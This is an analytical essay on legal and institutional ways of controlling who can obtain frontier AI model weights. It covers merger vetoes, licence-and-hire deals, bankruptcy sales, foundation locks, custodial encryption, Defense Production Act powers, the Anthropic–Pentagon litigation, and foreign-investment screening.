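Blocking a sale can hurt the people a guardian is meant to help, as happened at Hershey. In 2002 the trustees of its largest shareholder, a school, decided to sell the company because nearly all the school's money was in that one stock. Wrigley offered $12.5 billion. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, and local people feared losing their jobs. The trustees gave up. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, law professors whose study Fried and Reiter cite, estimated that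 stopping the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The school bore much of that loss.

Refusing a buyer may not keep it out of the industry. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two AI companies will do the public little good if other companies take up whatever the guarded ones turn down. Similarly, a rejected bidder could buy a different developer. The veto still helps if the first developer's model is much better than the others, but it prevents only the additional harm the buyer could have done with the better model.

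### Would the holder let a safer rival take over?

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safer project that was close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help it instead. It planned to work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

A merger would be one obvious way to carry out the promise, though the promise does not require a sale. According to press reports, after OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they asked Dario Amodei about combining OpenAI with Anthropic under his leadership, and he declined.

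It is doubtful whether the promise still stands. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described it as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome, and the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But Altman's *Our principles* (2026) left it out, and said only that OpenAI would probably sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews's *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here’s what’s changing* (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. OpenAI does not appear to have formally withdrawn the promise, but it always decided for itself whether a rival qualified, and it would be hard to find anyone who could make it comply now.

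Such a merger is still a useful test of who should hold a veto. Suppose a careful rival is ahead, and OpenAI would be worth $100 billion less to its shareholders if it stopped competing and merged with the rival. Venture investors would refuse unless the rival made up their loss. The founders and managers would lose their positions, though employees might do well if the rival wanted them. A government might prefer to keep two national champions, or its antitrust officials might object.

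The OpenAI Foundation's purpose gives it a reason to consent, because under the charter OpenAI also fulfils its mission if its work helps somebody else to achieve it. But the Foundation's 26 per cent stake would lose $26 billion, which its directors could have spent on good causes. A guardian with no shares would find it easier to consent.

The guardian would also need the legal freedom to approve a sale to the safer rival. If its instructions were only to keep the company independent, it would have to refuse. The sample contract might cause the same problem if the rival had more than five times OpenAI's computing power, because the rival would then count as a restricted buyer. The guardian could still consent, but only if its purpose required it to compare what would happen to the models under each owner, including the current one.

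## Can the weights change hands without a takeover?

A large company can get an AI developer's technology and the best of its staff without buying any shares, so a veto over mergers would not apply. Since 2024, several of the richest technology companies have done this by paying for a licence and hiring the people they want, leaving the developer as a smaller independent company.

### A licence and some job offers

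Microsoft set the pattern in March 2024 with Inflection, a chatbot developer that had raised $1.3 billion the year before. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024), Microsoft hired the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan and most of the 70 employees, and agreed to pay Inflection $650 million. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* divides this into $620 million for a licence and about $30 million for Inflection to give up any legal claims over the hiring. Investors would get back 1.1 to 1.5 times their investment.

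Microsoft formally bought none of Inflection's assets, but its licence almost certainly let it use the weights. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* describes a right to serve Inflection's models, and serving a model requires running its weights. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could keep using the models and license them to others.

In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion in a similar deal with Windsurf, which made a programming tool. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) reports that Google hired the chief executive, a co-founder and a small group of staff, and took no stake in the company. Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* describes the whole sum as a fee for a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent* reports that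 the sum also covers several years of pay for the new employees. None of these reports mentions weights. Google already had much stronger models, so it probably cared more about the team than about Windsurf's weights.

Nvidia's deal with Groq that December was much bigger, but Groq designs chips for running AI models and had no frontier model to license. IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025) reports that the founder, the president and other staff joined Nvidia. The companies did not disclose the price, and the usual figure of $20 billion comes from CNBC, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Nvidia Licenses Groq’s Inference Tech, Hires Leadership* notes. Eight months later, investors valued what remained of Groq at $3.5 billion, according to Dina's *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026). The two figures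 measure different things, but they suggest that most of the company's value had left without a merger.

Dina's main subject is Nvidia's August 2026 deal with Poolside, a developer of programming models. Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence, offer jobs to 109 employees and invest another $1 billion in the company. Poolside's founders stayed, and they insisted in a letter to investors that the deal was "not an acquisition".

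Accounts differ on whether Nvidia got any weights. Dina describes a licence to the software that Poolside used to build its models, while Yang's *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工* cites a Bloomberg report of a licence to the models themselves. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a buyer with the software, the staff and plenty of computers could train similar weights.

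The same month, Google was discussing a deal worth about $1.5 billion with Mechanize, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for training and testing AI agents, so here too a licence would help Google improve its own models rather than give it another company's.

Dina points out that these deals can avoid the regulatory review a purchase would bring. But regulators can still treat them as mergers. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, counted as a merger, and then cleared it. A developer's charter could likewise treat as a merger any deal in which one company licenses a covered model and hires a fifth of the research staff within a year.

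The holder of such a veto could refuse the licence but not stop the hiring. California, where many leading developers have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

Venture investors with preferred stock can often also veto dividends and share buybacks. That veto could affect these deals because the buyer pays the developer, which then has to use one of those two methods to pass the money on to shareholders. Investors rarely have a reason to block a payment to themselves, though. Poolside planned to distribute its whole $6 billion by the end of 2027. If a safety body had to approve the payout, investors would be much less keen on a deal that the body opposed.

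### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

A partner may already have a right to use a developer's models when a bidder appears. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products" would continue through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. OpenAI published the same terms, and neither announcement mentions weights.

The October 2025 version of the agreement was more specific. OpenAI said at the time that Microsoft had rights to model weights and to the code for running and fine-tuning models. Its rights also covered any models built after OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

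OpenAI put models meant only for research or internal use in a separate category with its confidential development methods. Microsoft's rights to this category were to last until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. Fortune (2025) read the terms as giving Microsoft no access to the weights of research models. OpenAI's wording seems to allow some use of those models but leaves unclear whether Microsoft could have the weights. The April announcement mentions neither the research category nor the guardrails, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the older arrangement survives.

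The OpenAI Foundation could refuse to let Microsoft buy OpenAI, but that would not end Microsoft's licence, and Microsoft has the data centres to scale up a model. Giving the Foundation a new veto over transfers would probably not affect rights that OpenAI had already granted.

A standing licence may also reach companies that the developer buys later. OpenAI had planned to buy Windsurf before Google stepped in. Neowin's *Google snags Windsurf CEO for $2.4 billion, bolsters AI coding for Gemini* reports that OpenAI pulled out because it was worried that Microsoft's rights would give Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology.

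A guardian therefore needs a say when the company first signs a long licence. Anthropic's trustees had no such say, because the company's September 2026 charter gave them only a right to notice.

### When shareholders get a vote on a sale

Under section 271 of Delaware's corporation law, a company needs the approval of a majority of its outstanding voting stock to "sell, lease or exchange" all or substantially all of its assets. As with mergers, preferred stockholders have no separate vote unless the charter gives them one.

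The leading modern case involves Hollinger International. In February 2004, its pill stopped Conrad Black from selling control of the company to the Barclay brothers. Hollinger then auctioned its London newspaper group, which published the *Daily Telegraph*, and the Barclays won it for about $1.2 billion. Black's holding company, which controlled most of Hollinger's votes, sued for a shareholder vote on the sale.

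Leo Strine, the judge who had upheld the pill, refused. He read "substantially all" as "essentially everything". The Telegraph group made up somewhat more than half of Hollinger's value, but the company would still have the *Chicago Sun-Times* and other newspapers, which were profitable and could carry on without it. The Telegraph's prestige did not change his mind, because he was concerned with the newspapers' economic value to the company. The pill kept the Barclays from buying Hollinger, but a few months later Hollinger sold them the Telegraph.

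The boundary is not exact. In 1981 another Delaware judge required a vote on the sale of a subsidiary that held about 51 per cent of its parent's assets. But under Strine's reading, an AI developer might sell its best model outright without a shareholder vote, as long as it kept a viable business, such as older models with paying customers and a successor in training.

An exclusive licence can be close to a sale, because a developer that gives one company the sole and permanent right to use its only valuable model has little left. The National Venture Capital Association's template charter, which many American start-ups adapt, treats an exclusive licence of substantially all the assets like a sale and usually gives preferred investors a vote on it.

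A non-exclusive licence is different because the developer keeps its weights, staff and customers. A shareholder might argue that a second copy in a powerful competitor's hands destroys most of the model's value, but the company would not have sold, leased or exchanged substantially all of its assets. No Delaware court appears to have decided the question for model weights. The OpenAI Foundation's veto over sales of material assets has a lower threshold than section 271, but a licence to run a copy may not count as a sale.

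### A factory and a file

A developer that licenses its weights keeps the model and loses only the customers the licensee takes. A steel company that sells a mill loses the mill, so it will want a price that makes up for all the steel the mill would have produced.

If a model would earn its developer $10 billion a year for two years before a better one replaced it, selling it outright would cost the developer $20 billion in lost earnings. Licensing a copy to a company that would take only 5 per cent of the business would cost $1 billion, so any fee above that would be profitable. The licensee would get the same weights for perhaps a twentieth of the price, and the developer could license them again to somebody else.

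Every new holder is another place from which the weights might leak. If each holder has a 2 per cent chance a year of letting somebody misuse or steal them, and these chances are independent, the yearly risk with *n* holders is

1 − 0.98^*n*

That is about 10 per cent with five holders and 33 per cent with twenty. A mill sold twenty times still has only one owner at a time.

A stolen or licensed copy of the weights loses value as better models appear, so rights to future models are especially important. Microsoft's licence runs long enough to cover several generations of models that OpenAI has not yet built.

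### What happens in a bankruptcy

A developer that cannot pay its debts may have to sell its weights, whatever its charter requires. In an American reorganisation, the existing managers usually keep running the company under a judge's supervision. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets them sell assets outside the ordinary course of business, including nearly everything the company owns, with the judge's approval and no shareholder vote. They typically find an opening bidder and invite others to beat its price before seeking approval. The judge mainly considers whether the company has a sound business reason to sell and whether the process was fair.

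In a bankruptcy sale, creditors want the highest price, and the buyer usually takes the assets free of earlier claims. A safety contract might not survive the bankruptcy. The Bankruptcy Code lets a company reject many contracts that it has not finished performing. The other party is left with a claim for damages, which would be worth little to a guardian. The guardian would argue that its right to an injunction should still bind the company, but it could not count on winning.

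The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, holding data on about 15 million customers. The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million, but a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki won with $305 million. More than two dozen states tried to stop any sale of the data without customers' permission. The court had a privacy ombudsman examine the sale because the Bankruptcy Code contains special protections for personal information. The Code has no similar rule requiring anyone to examine what a buyer intends to do with a dangerous AI model.

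Lenders often have the first claim on the weights. A company can pledge its intellectual property as security for a loan, and a loan secured on "all assets" will generally include the weights even if neither side considered them. In a section 363 bankruptcy sale, such a lender can normally bid the debt it is owed instead of cash, so a lender owed $20 billion can offer $20 billion for the weights without any new money.

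An unwanted buyer could reach this position by buying the loan. Hybrid Tech, an investment company, did this with the electric carmaker Fisker in 2013. It paid the US government $25 million for a loan on which Fisker still owed about $168 million, and planned to use the debt to buy Fisker's assets. A judge limited its bid to the $25 million it had paid, partly so that others could compete. The Chinese car parts company Wanxiang won the auction for $149 million. The limit made the auction fairer to creditors but did not help select a suitable owner for the technology.

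A lender may not need a bankruptcy to sell the weights. Since 2023, Delaware law has let secured lenders who are enforcing their rights sell a loan's collateral without a shareholder vote. A developer worried about this would have to bar itself from pledging the weights, which would make borrowing more expensive.

If a bankrupt developer tries to cancel a licence to its patents, copyrights or trade secrets, the Code generally lets the licensee keep using them as long as it keeps paying. A careless licensee might therefore keep using the weights even after they are sold to a careful new owner.

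### Can a preferred holder stop the filing?

The holder of a special share might try to veto the bankruptcy. Judges distrust such vetoes, particularly when a lender holds them.

Intervention Energy, an oil and gas company, broke the terms of a loan from EIG, an investment firm. In return for more time, it gave EIG one ownership unit for $1 and changed its operating agreement to require every owner's consent to a bankruptcy filing. It filed anyway in 2016, and Kevin Carey, a bankruptcy judge in Delaware, let the case go ahead. He thought EIG was really a creditor, had acquired its single unit only to block a bankruptcy, and owed no duty to anyone else when it used that power. A company cannot validly promise a lender that it will never seek bankruptcy protection, and he saw this arrangement as the same promise in another form.

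The preferred holder won in the case of Franchise Services of North America, a car rental company. A subsidiary of the investment bank Macquarie had paid $15 million for preferred stock, convertible into nearly half of the company, and the charter required the subsidiary's consent to a bankruptcy. Franchise Services filed for bankruptcy without asking for it, and in 2018 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the bankruptcy case. Macquarie also claimed that the company owed it about $3 million in fees, but the court did not think this cancelled the voting rights of a genuine investor.

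Those two rulings suggest that a preferred holder can block a bankruptcy filing if it has a real investment at stake. But in 2020 another Delaware bankruptcy judge, Mary Walrath, let the manufacturer Pace Industries file over a preferred shareholder's objection. Delaware's bankruptcy court does not have to follow the appeals court that decided the Franchise Services case, so the outcome may depend on where the developer files.

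A safety body with one golden share would be in an awkward position because it would not be a creditor like EIG or have an investment like Macquarie's. A charter that required it to consider the interests of the company and its creditors would strengthen its argument, but would also make it harder for the body to refuse.

Stopping the bankruptcy filing may be a bad idea, because a filing automatically stops most lenders from seizing assets. Without one, a lender with a claim on the weights could enforce it. Unpaid creditors can also ask the court to put the company into bankruptcy, and the preferred holder's veto would not cover their petition.

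### Dofasco's five-year lock

A developer could try to make the weights themselves impossible to sell, no matter how the company changed hands. Two European companies did something similar with a business that a bidder planned to sell.

The steelmaker Arcelor bought Dofasco, a Canadian rival, in early 2006. Mittal Steel then made a hostile bid for Arcelor and promised to sell Dofasco to the German company ThyssenKrupp. Arcelor responded in April by transferring its Dofasco shares to a Dutch foundation for up to five years. Arcelor could still manage Dofasco and keep its profits, but it now needed the consent of the foundation's three directors to sell the company.

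Arcelor agreed to merge with Mittal that June, after Mittal raised its offer. Mittal then wanted to carry out the sale, partly because American antitrust officials were demanding that it sell a mill. The foundation's directors refused to release the shares, and a Dutch court rejected ThyssenKrupp's attempt to force them to. The combined company had to sell a mill in Maryland instead.

The lock on Dofasco held even after the board that created it changed sides, which a redeemable pill cannot do. But it only blocked a sale to ThyssenKrupp, so Dofasco ended up with Mittal, the bidder Arcelor had been fighting. A foundation that could only refuse to transfer an AI model's weights would have the same weakness, because the developer's new owner could use the model without moving the weights.

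### Suez bargains its lock away

The French utility Suez set up a Dutch foundation in September 2020, when its rival Veolia was preparing to buy it. The foundation could prevent a sale of Suez's French water business for four years. Veolia had arranged to sell that business to the investment fund Meridiam, because competition authorities were unlikely to let France's two biggest water companies combine. Without that sale, the takeover might fail.

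Veolia bought 29.9 per cent of Suez from the energy company Engie that October and later bid €18 a share for the rest. France's market regulator objected to the foundation in April 2021, saying it interfered with the free play of bids. Within weeks Veolia raised its price by almost 14 per cent, to €20.50, and Suez agreed to lift the lock. The French water business became part of a new, independent Suez, whose owners included Meridiam.

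Shareholders benefited, and the new Suez was larger than the business Veolia had first planned to sell. But Suez's directors used the lock to bargain and gave it up when they got better terms. The Dofasco foundation is a better model for AI weights because its directors kept refusing after the company wanted them to agree.

### What a lock on weights would need

A separate company would have to own the weights and license the developer to run and improve the model. A trust or foundation would choose that company's directors. American courts generally do not let the holder of a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence transfer it without the owner's consent, and many apply this rule in bankruptcy too. A bankrupt developer could then sell its offices and customer contracts but perhaps not its right to use the model. But nobody knows how far patents or copyright protect model weights, and the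 Bankruptcy Code overrides many contractual bans on transferring a licence.

The developer would need to set this up while it was financially healthy. If an insolvent company donates its main asset to a foundation, its creditors can ask a court to reverse the transfer, often for several years afterwards. The licence would also have to restrict retraining and changes to the safeguards, or end after a change of control, because the developer would otherwise keep the licence when someone bought its shares.

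The separate company's directors must be hard to replace. The shopping centre owner General Growth Properties had put many of its malls in separate companies, which needed their independent managers' approval to file for bankruptcy. Shortly before it filed in 2009, General Growth replaced some of those managers with people it thought more suitable, and the court let the cases continue. An AI developer with the power to replace the directors of the company holding its weights could do so before a sale.

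Owning the weights on paper achieves little if the developer's engineers can copy the files. An outside custodian would have to control the encryption keys at all times, not just during a sale, and release them only to approved computers. Dobler (2026), in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*, reports a similar commercial arrangement in which Microsoft will license the weights of its own MAI models to customers, who can adapt them but may run them only on Azure. Because Microsoft controls Azure, this restricts its customers but not Microsoft itself. A guardian would need a custodian that neither the developer nor its cloud provider controlled.

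A trustee cannot sign a consent form for every copy, because a popular model runs on thousands of machines and software constantly loads new copies of it. Instead, the custodian could automatically approve copies at a fixed list of data centres, up to an agreed amount of computing power, and ask the guardian about anything else. Without the limit on computing power, a new owner could scale up the model by adding computers to an approved site.

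The rule must also cover altered copies and imitations of the model, because an agreement that covered only the original file would not apply to them. Engineers can compress a model by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. Retraining changes the numbers, and a developer can train a new model to imitate the old one's answers.

The successor model is the hardest to include. Its weights are created on the computers that train it, so the custodian would need control from the start of training. Researchers would then have to work through the custodian's systems every day, and a fault there could hold up the whole company. If the lock covered only finished models, a new owner could wait a few months and use the successor.

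## Can share rights stop a government from taking the weights?

No share right can stop a government that has the legal power to take a model's weights. A consent right can block a merger because it binds the company and its shareholders, but a government can get the weights without a merger. If a statute lets the government order the company to supply them, the statute overrides the company's charter, and executives who refuse may face fines or prison.

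A guardian with a contractual veto over transfers would do no better. Its position would be much like that of Omnia, a company with a contract to buy steel plate cheaply. In 1918 the American government requisitioned the steel maker's entire output of plate for the year, and Omnia lost its purchase. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract.

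### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before any others. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces up to a year in prison. The Act protects a company from paying damages if it breaks other contracts to comply, so a guardian could not make a developer pay for obeying.

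The Biden administration used the Act in 2023 to make AI developers report safety-test results and details of large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Whether the Act reaches model weights became a pressing question in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, wrote the next day that the answer depends on what the government is demanding, and that the statute's ambiguities "cut both ways". It could make at least four demands:

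- Priority access to a model the company already sells. The Act fairly clearly allows this, and the developer might have to serve the military before its other customers.
- The same model without the terms that restrict its use. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. A developer would argue that these include limits on use, and the government would reply that they mean price and payment.
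- A copy of the weights. Most developers of closed models sell access to a model rather than the files, and the rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. That argument is weaker for a company that already installs copies on customers' systems.
- A retrained model that no longer refuses certain requests. This is the most doubtful demand, because the product does not exist yet.

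Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, treat the threat against Anthropic as the last kind, an attempt to make a company redesign its product's "safety architecture". No court appears to have decided whether the Act allows any of the four kinds when the product is an AI model.

### Emergency powers and seizure

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings in property that a foreigner has an interest in. The president could use it to freeze a sale to a foreign buyer. It would be poorly suited to taking an American developer's weights, because it mostly lets the president forbid transactions. It allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who were involved.

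A president without a statute to rely on is in a much weaker position. In April 1952, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could not, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

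Congress can authorise a seizure at any time. The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. A section of the Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. That section refers to "articles or materials", so the government would have to persuade a judge that the phrase covers model weights.

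### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided that this property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its pesticides, and a 1978 law let the agency publish some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications. The court held that Monsanto could claim compensation for data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law had promised to keep trade secrets confidential. It had no claim for data submitted later, because it had known and accepted the new conditions when it submitted that data.

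Weights that a developer keeps secret would very probably qualify as a trade secret. But the court told Monsanto to seek compensation and refused to stop the agency from using the data. An AI developer would likewise be arguing over compensation after the government had the weights.

The government might also pay little for the weights. Suppose a model earns $10 billion a year for two years, and the government accounts for 2 per cent of sales. If the government takes a copy, keeps it secret and stops paying for access, the developer loses about $400 million but keeps its other customers. Compensation based on that loss would be small compared with the model's value, and it would go to the company, not to anyone the government might harm with the model.

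Under the *Monsanto* ruling, the terms on which a developer voluntarily shares a model also matter. According to The Cairo Review, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release, with confidentiality protections. A clear promise of confidentiality would strengthen a developer's claim if the government later used the model for another purpose.

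### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

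According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

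Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors they could no longer do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. By then, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act.

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two different laws. The following morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. Two days earlier, Michael had written the memorandum in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable security threat.

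### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The government appealed a week later, according to Anthropic's brief in the other case (Anthropic, 2026).

Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, largely in Anthropic's favour. She ruled that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had not given the company a hearing first. The law Hegseth had used in this case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the law did not let him forbid contractors to do unrelated business with the company. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier.

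The other case concerned a broader 2018 law and went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges' comparison of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with interference in wartime military purchasing.

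On 25 September the same court upheld the designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought Hegseth had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to allow the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that a supplier's good intentions made no difference. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

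Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to do so because it had overturned several rulings for the executive since 2018. MeriTalk reports that in the California case, Lin refused to suspend her judgment for even seven days. It is unclear whether the government has appealed against the final judgment as well as the March order. Unless a higher court intervenes, Anthropic remains subject to only one of the two designations.

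### What protected Anthropic

Anthropic's share structure did not protect it, because nobody was trying to buy shares. Its legal protection came from the Constitution, the limits Congress had written into the narrower law, and a judge willing to enforce both. The company's refusal also held because the Pentagon never tried to use the Defense Production Act, so it is unknown whether the Act would have worked.

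*Youngstown* did not help Anthropic much. The company argued that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its other claims but rejected this one, because the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. The seizure of a steel mill, as in *Youngstown*, is easier to challenge than a decision about what the government will buy.

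The government's carelessness also contributed to the victory in California. Lin relied on angry public posts by Trump and Hegseth, a four-page memorandum written after the decision, and Michael's friendly email. If officials had kept quiet and spent six weeks preparing a proper file, they would have been harder to beat in court.

None of these rulings concerned whether the government could have the weights. The Pentagon could already run Claude on systems that Anthropic did not control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see how a model was being used, change it or shut it down after supplying it to the department or its contractor. Only a contract barred the two forbidden uses. If the department had quietly broken it, neither Anthropic nor a guardian would necessarily have known.

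Governments can also make refusal very expensive without seizing anything. Anthropic gave evidence that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A guardian's consent right could help the directors resist such pressure, because they could truthfully say that they had no power to agree. But the right could also backfire, because under the Washington court's reading of the 2018 law, the government might argue that a guardian with a say over safeguards was one more person who could interfere with a military system.

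### Control without nationalisation

Nationalisation means the state takes ownership of a company. The Cairo Review describes it as the most extreme of a range of controls and says Washington is more likely to proceed in stages. The government would begin with reporting and testing, then set conditions on the release of models, then bring developers into classified work. It would take over a company only if those steps failed or a crisis occurred. China, on this account, has even less need to nationalise its developers, because it can already steer them through licensing, state contracts and access to computing.

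Some of these controls already exist in America. In 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Claude Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, because it believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. Trump has shown interest in the government owning stakes in leading AI developers, and his administration has already taken one in the chipmaker Intel. If the government bought shares in a developer, a consent right would bind it as a shareholder, but it would keep all its powers as a government.

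Staff may be a better protection than shares. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked at a frontier developer, imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its refusals. A few important researchers leave, work slows down, investors and customers drift away, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. This is plausible if the government wants a steady supply of new models. But if it wants one model for a cyber operation next month, it can accept that the company will be in ruins a year later.

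### TikTok, Nexperia and Manus

Governments have also forced owners to sell technology companies, or stopped them from controlling the ones they keep. In April 2024 Congress gave the Chinese company ByteDance until the following January to sell TikTok's American business. If it didn't sell, app stores and hosting companies would face penalties for carrying the app. Congress therefore did not need ByteDance's consent, and the founder's control of the company did not help it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law.

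For a year, Trump put off enforcing the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the business, with Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX each holding 15 per cent and ByteDance just under 20. The recommendation algorithm was harder to transfer than the shares because China had restricted exports of such software since 2020, so ByteDance licensed it to the joint venture instead of selling it. An AI developer's home government could similarly let a foreign buyer acquire the company but stop the weights from leaving the country.

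In September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give a minister power to block or reverse important decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia for a year. He feared that Nexperia's Chinese parent, Wingtech, was moving technology and production out of Europe. Wingtech owned the whole company, so no shareholder vote could have restrained it. At the request of other Nexperia managers, a Dutch court then suspended the chief executive and put nearly all the shares under an independent administrator.

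China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers around the world began to run short of them. The minister suspended his order in November, though the court's measures remained. His legal power was much stronger than any consent right, but China could make it too damaging to use.

Meta's purchase of Manus shows that moving a company abroad may not free it from its original home country's government. Manus, which builds AI agents on other companies' models, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials opened a review, and in April 2026 they prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. An acquisition of an AI company is much harder to undo than to prevent, because the buyer's engineers still know what they learned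 from it.

### Governments that screen buyers

Most large economies review some foreign investments before they go ahead. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government officials, examines foreign purchases that might threaten national security, and the president can forbid them. Its powers come from a section of the Defense Production Act. Japan's government used a similar review to stop MBK from buying Makino after Makino's board had welcomed the offer.

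CFIUS can stop a hostile bid too. In 2018 Broadcom, then based in Singapore, was trying to buy the American chip designer Qualcomm for $117 billion and had nominated its own candidates for the board. CFIUS considered what Broadcom would do with the technology, not just the price, and worried that it would cut Qualcomm's long-term research and let China's Huawei take the lead in mobile networks. Trump blocked the purchase and disqualified all 15 of Broadcom's candidates. A poison pill cannot disqualify a bidder's board candidates.

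However, Broadcom was already moving its legal home to the United States, and CFIUS would generally have had no authority over an American company with identical plans. A domestic bidder for an AI developer would probably face an antitrust review, but that review would cover harm to competition, not whether the new owner would weaken a model's safeguards.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act is broader because it lets ministers examine buyers of any nationality, including British ones, and review purchases or licences of assets such as software. Their first prohibition, in July 2022, stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensor technology to a Chinese company. A law like this could cover a licence of model weights, which a veto over mergers would miss.

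| | Whom it screens | Test | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private veto | Any buyer the charter or contract covers | The holder's stated purpose | Shareholders may sue or remove the holder |
| CFIUS | Foreign buyers | Threat to national security | Elected president; courts cannot review his finding, but buyers can see the unclassified evidence |
| British review | Buyers of any nationality | Risk to national security | Elected ministers; buyers can ask a court to review the decision |

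American export law could control transfers of weights directly, but has not done so consistently. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule requiring licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Should governments make the decision?

Governments have some large advantages over a private guardian. They have intelligence about who is behind a bidder, and they can punish people who lie to them. They can also apply one rule to every developer, so that a buyer turned away by Anthropic cannot try a weaker rival instead. The officials who decide receive no share of the premium, and voters can remove the politicians above them. Five trustees who choose their own successors have a much weaker claim than a government does to decide who may control a technology that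 affects everyone.

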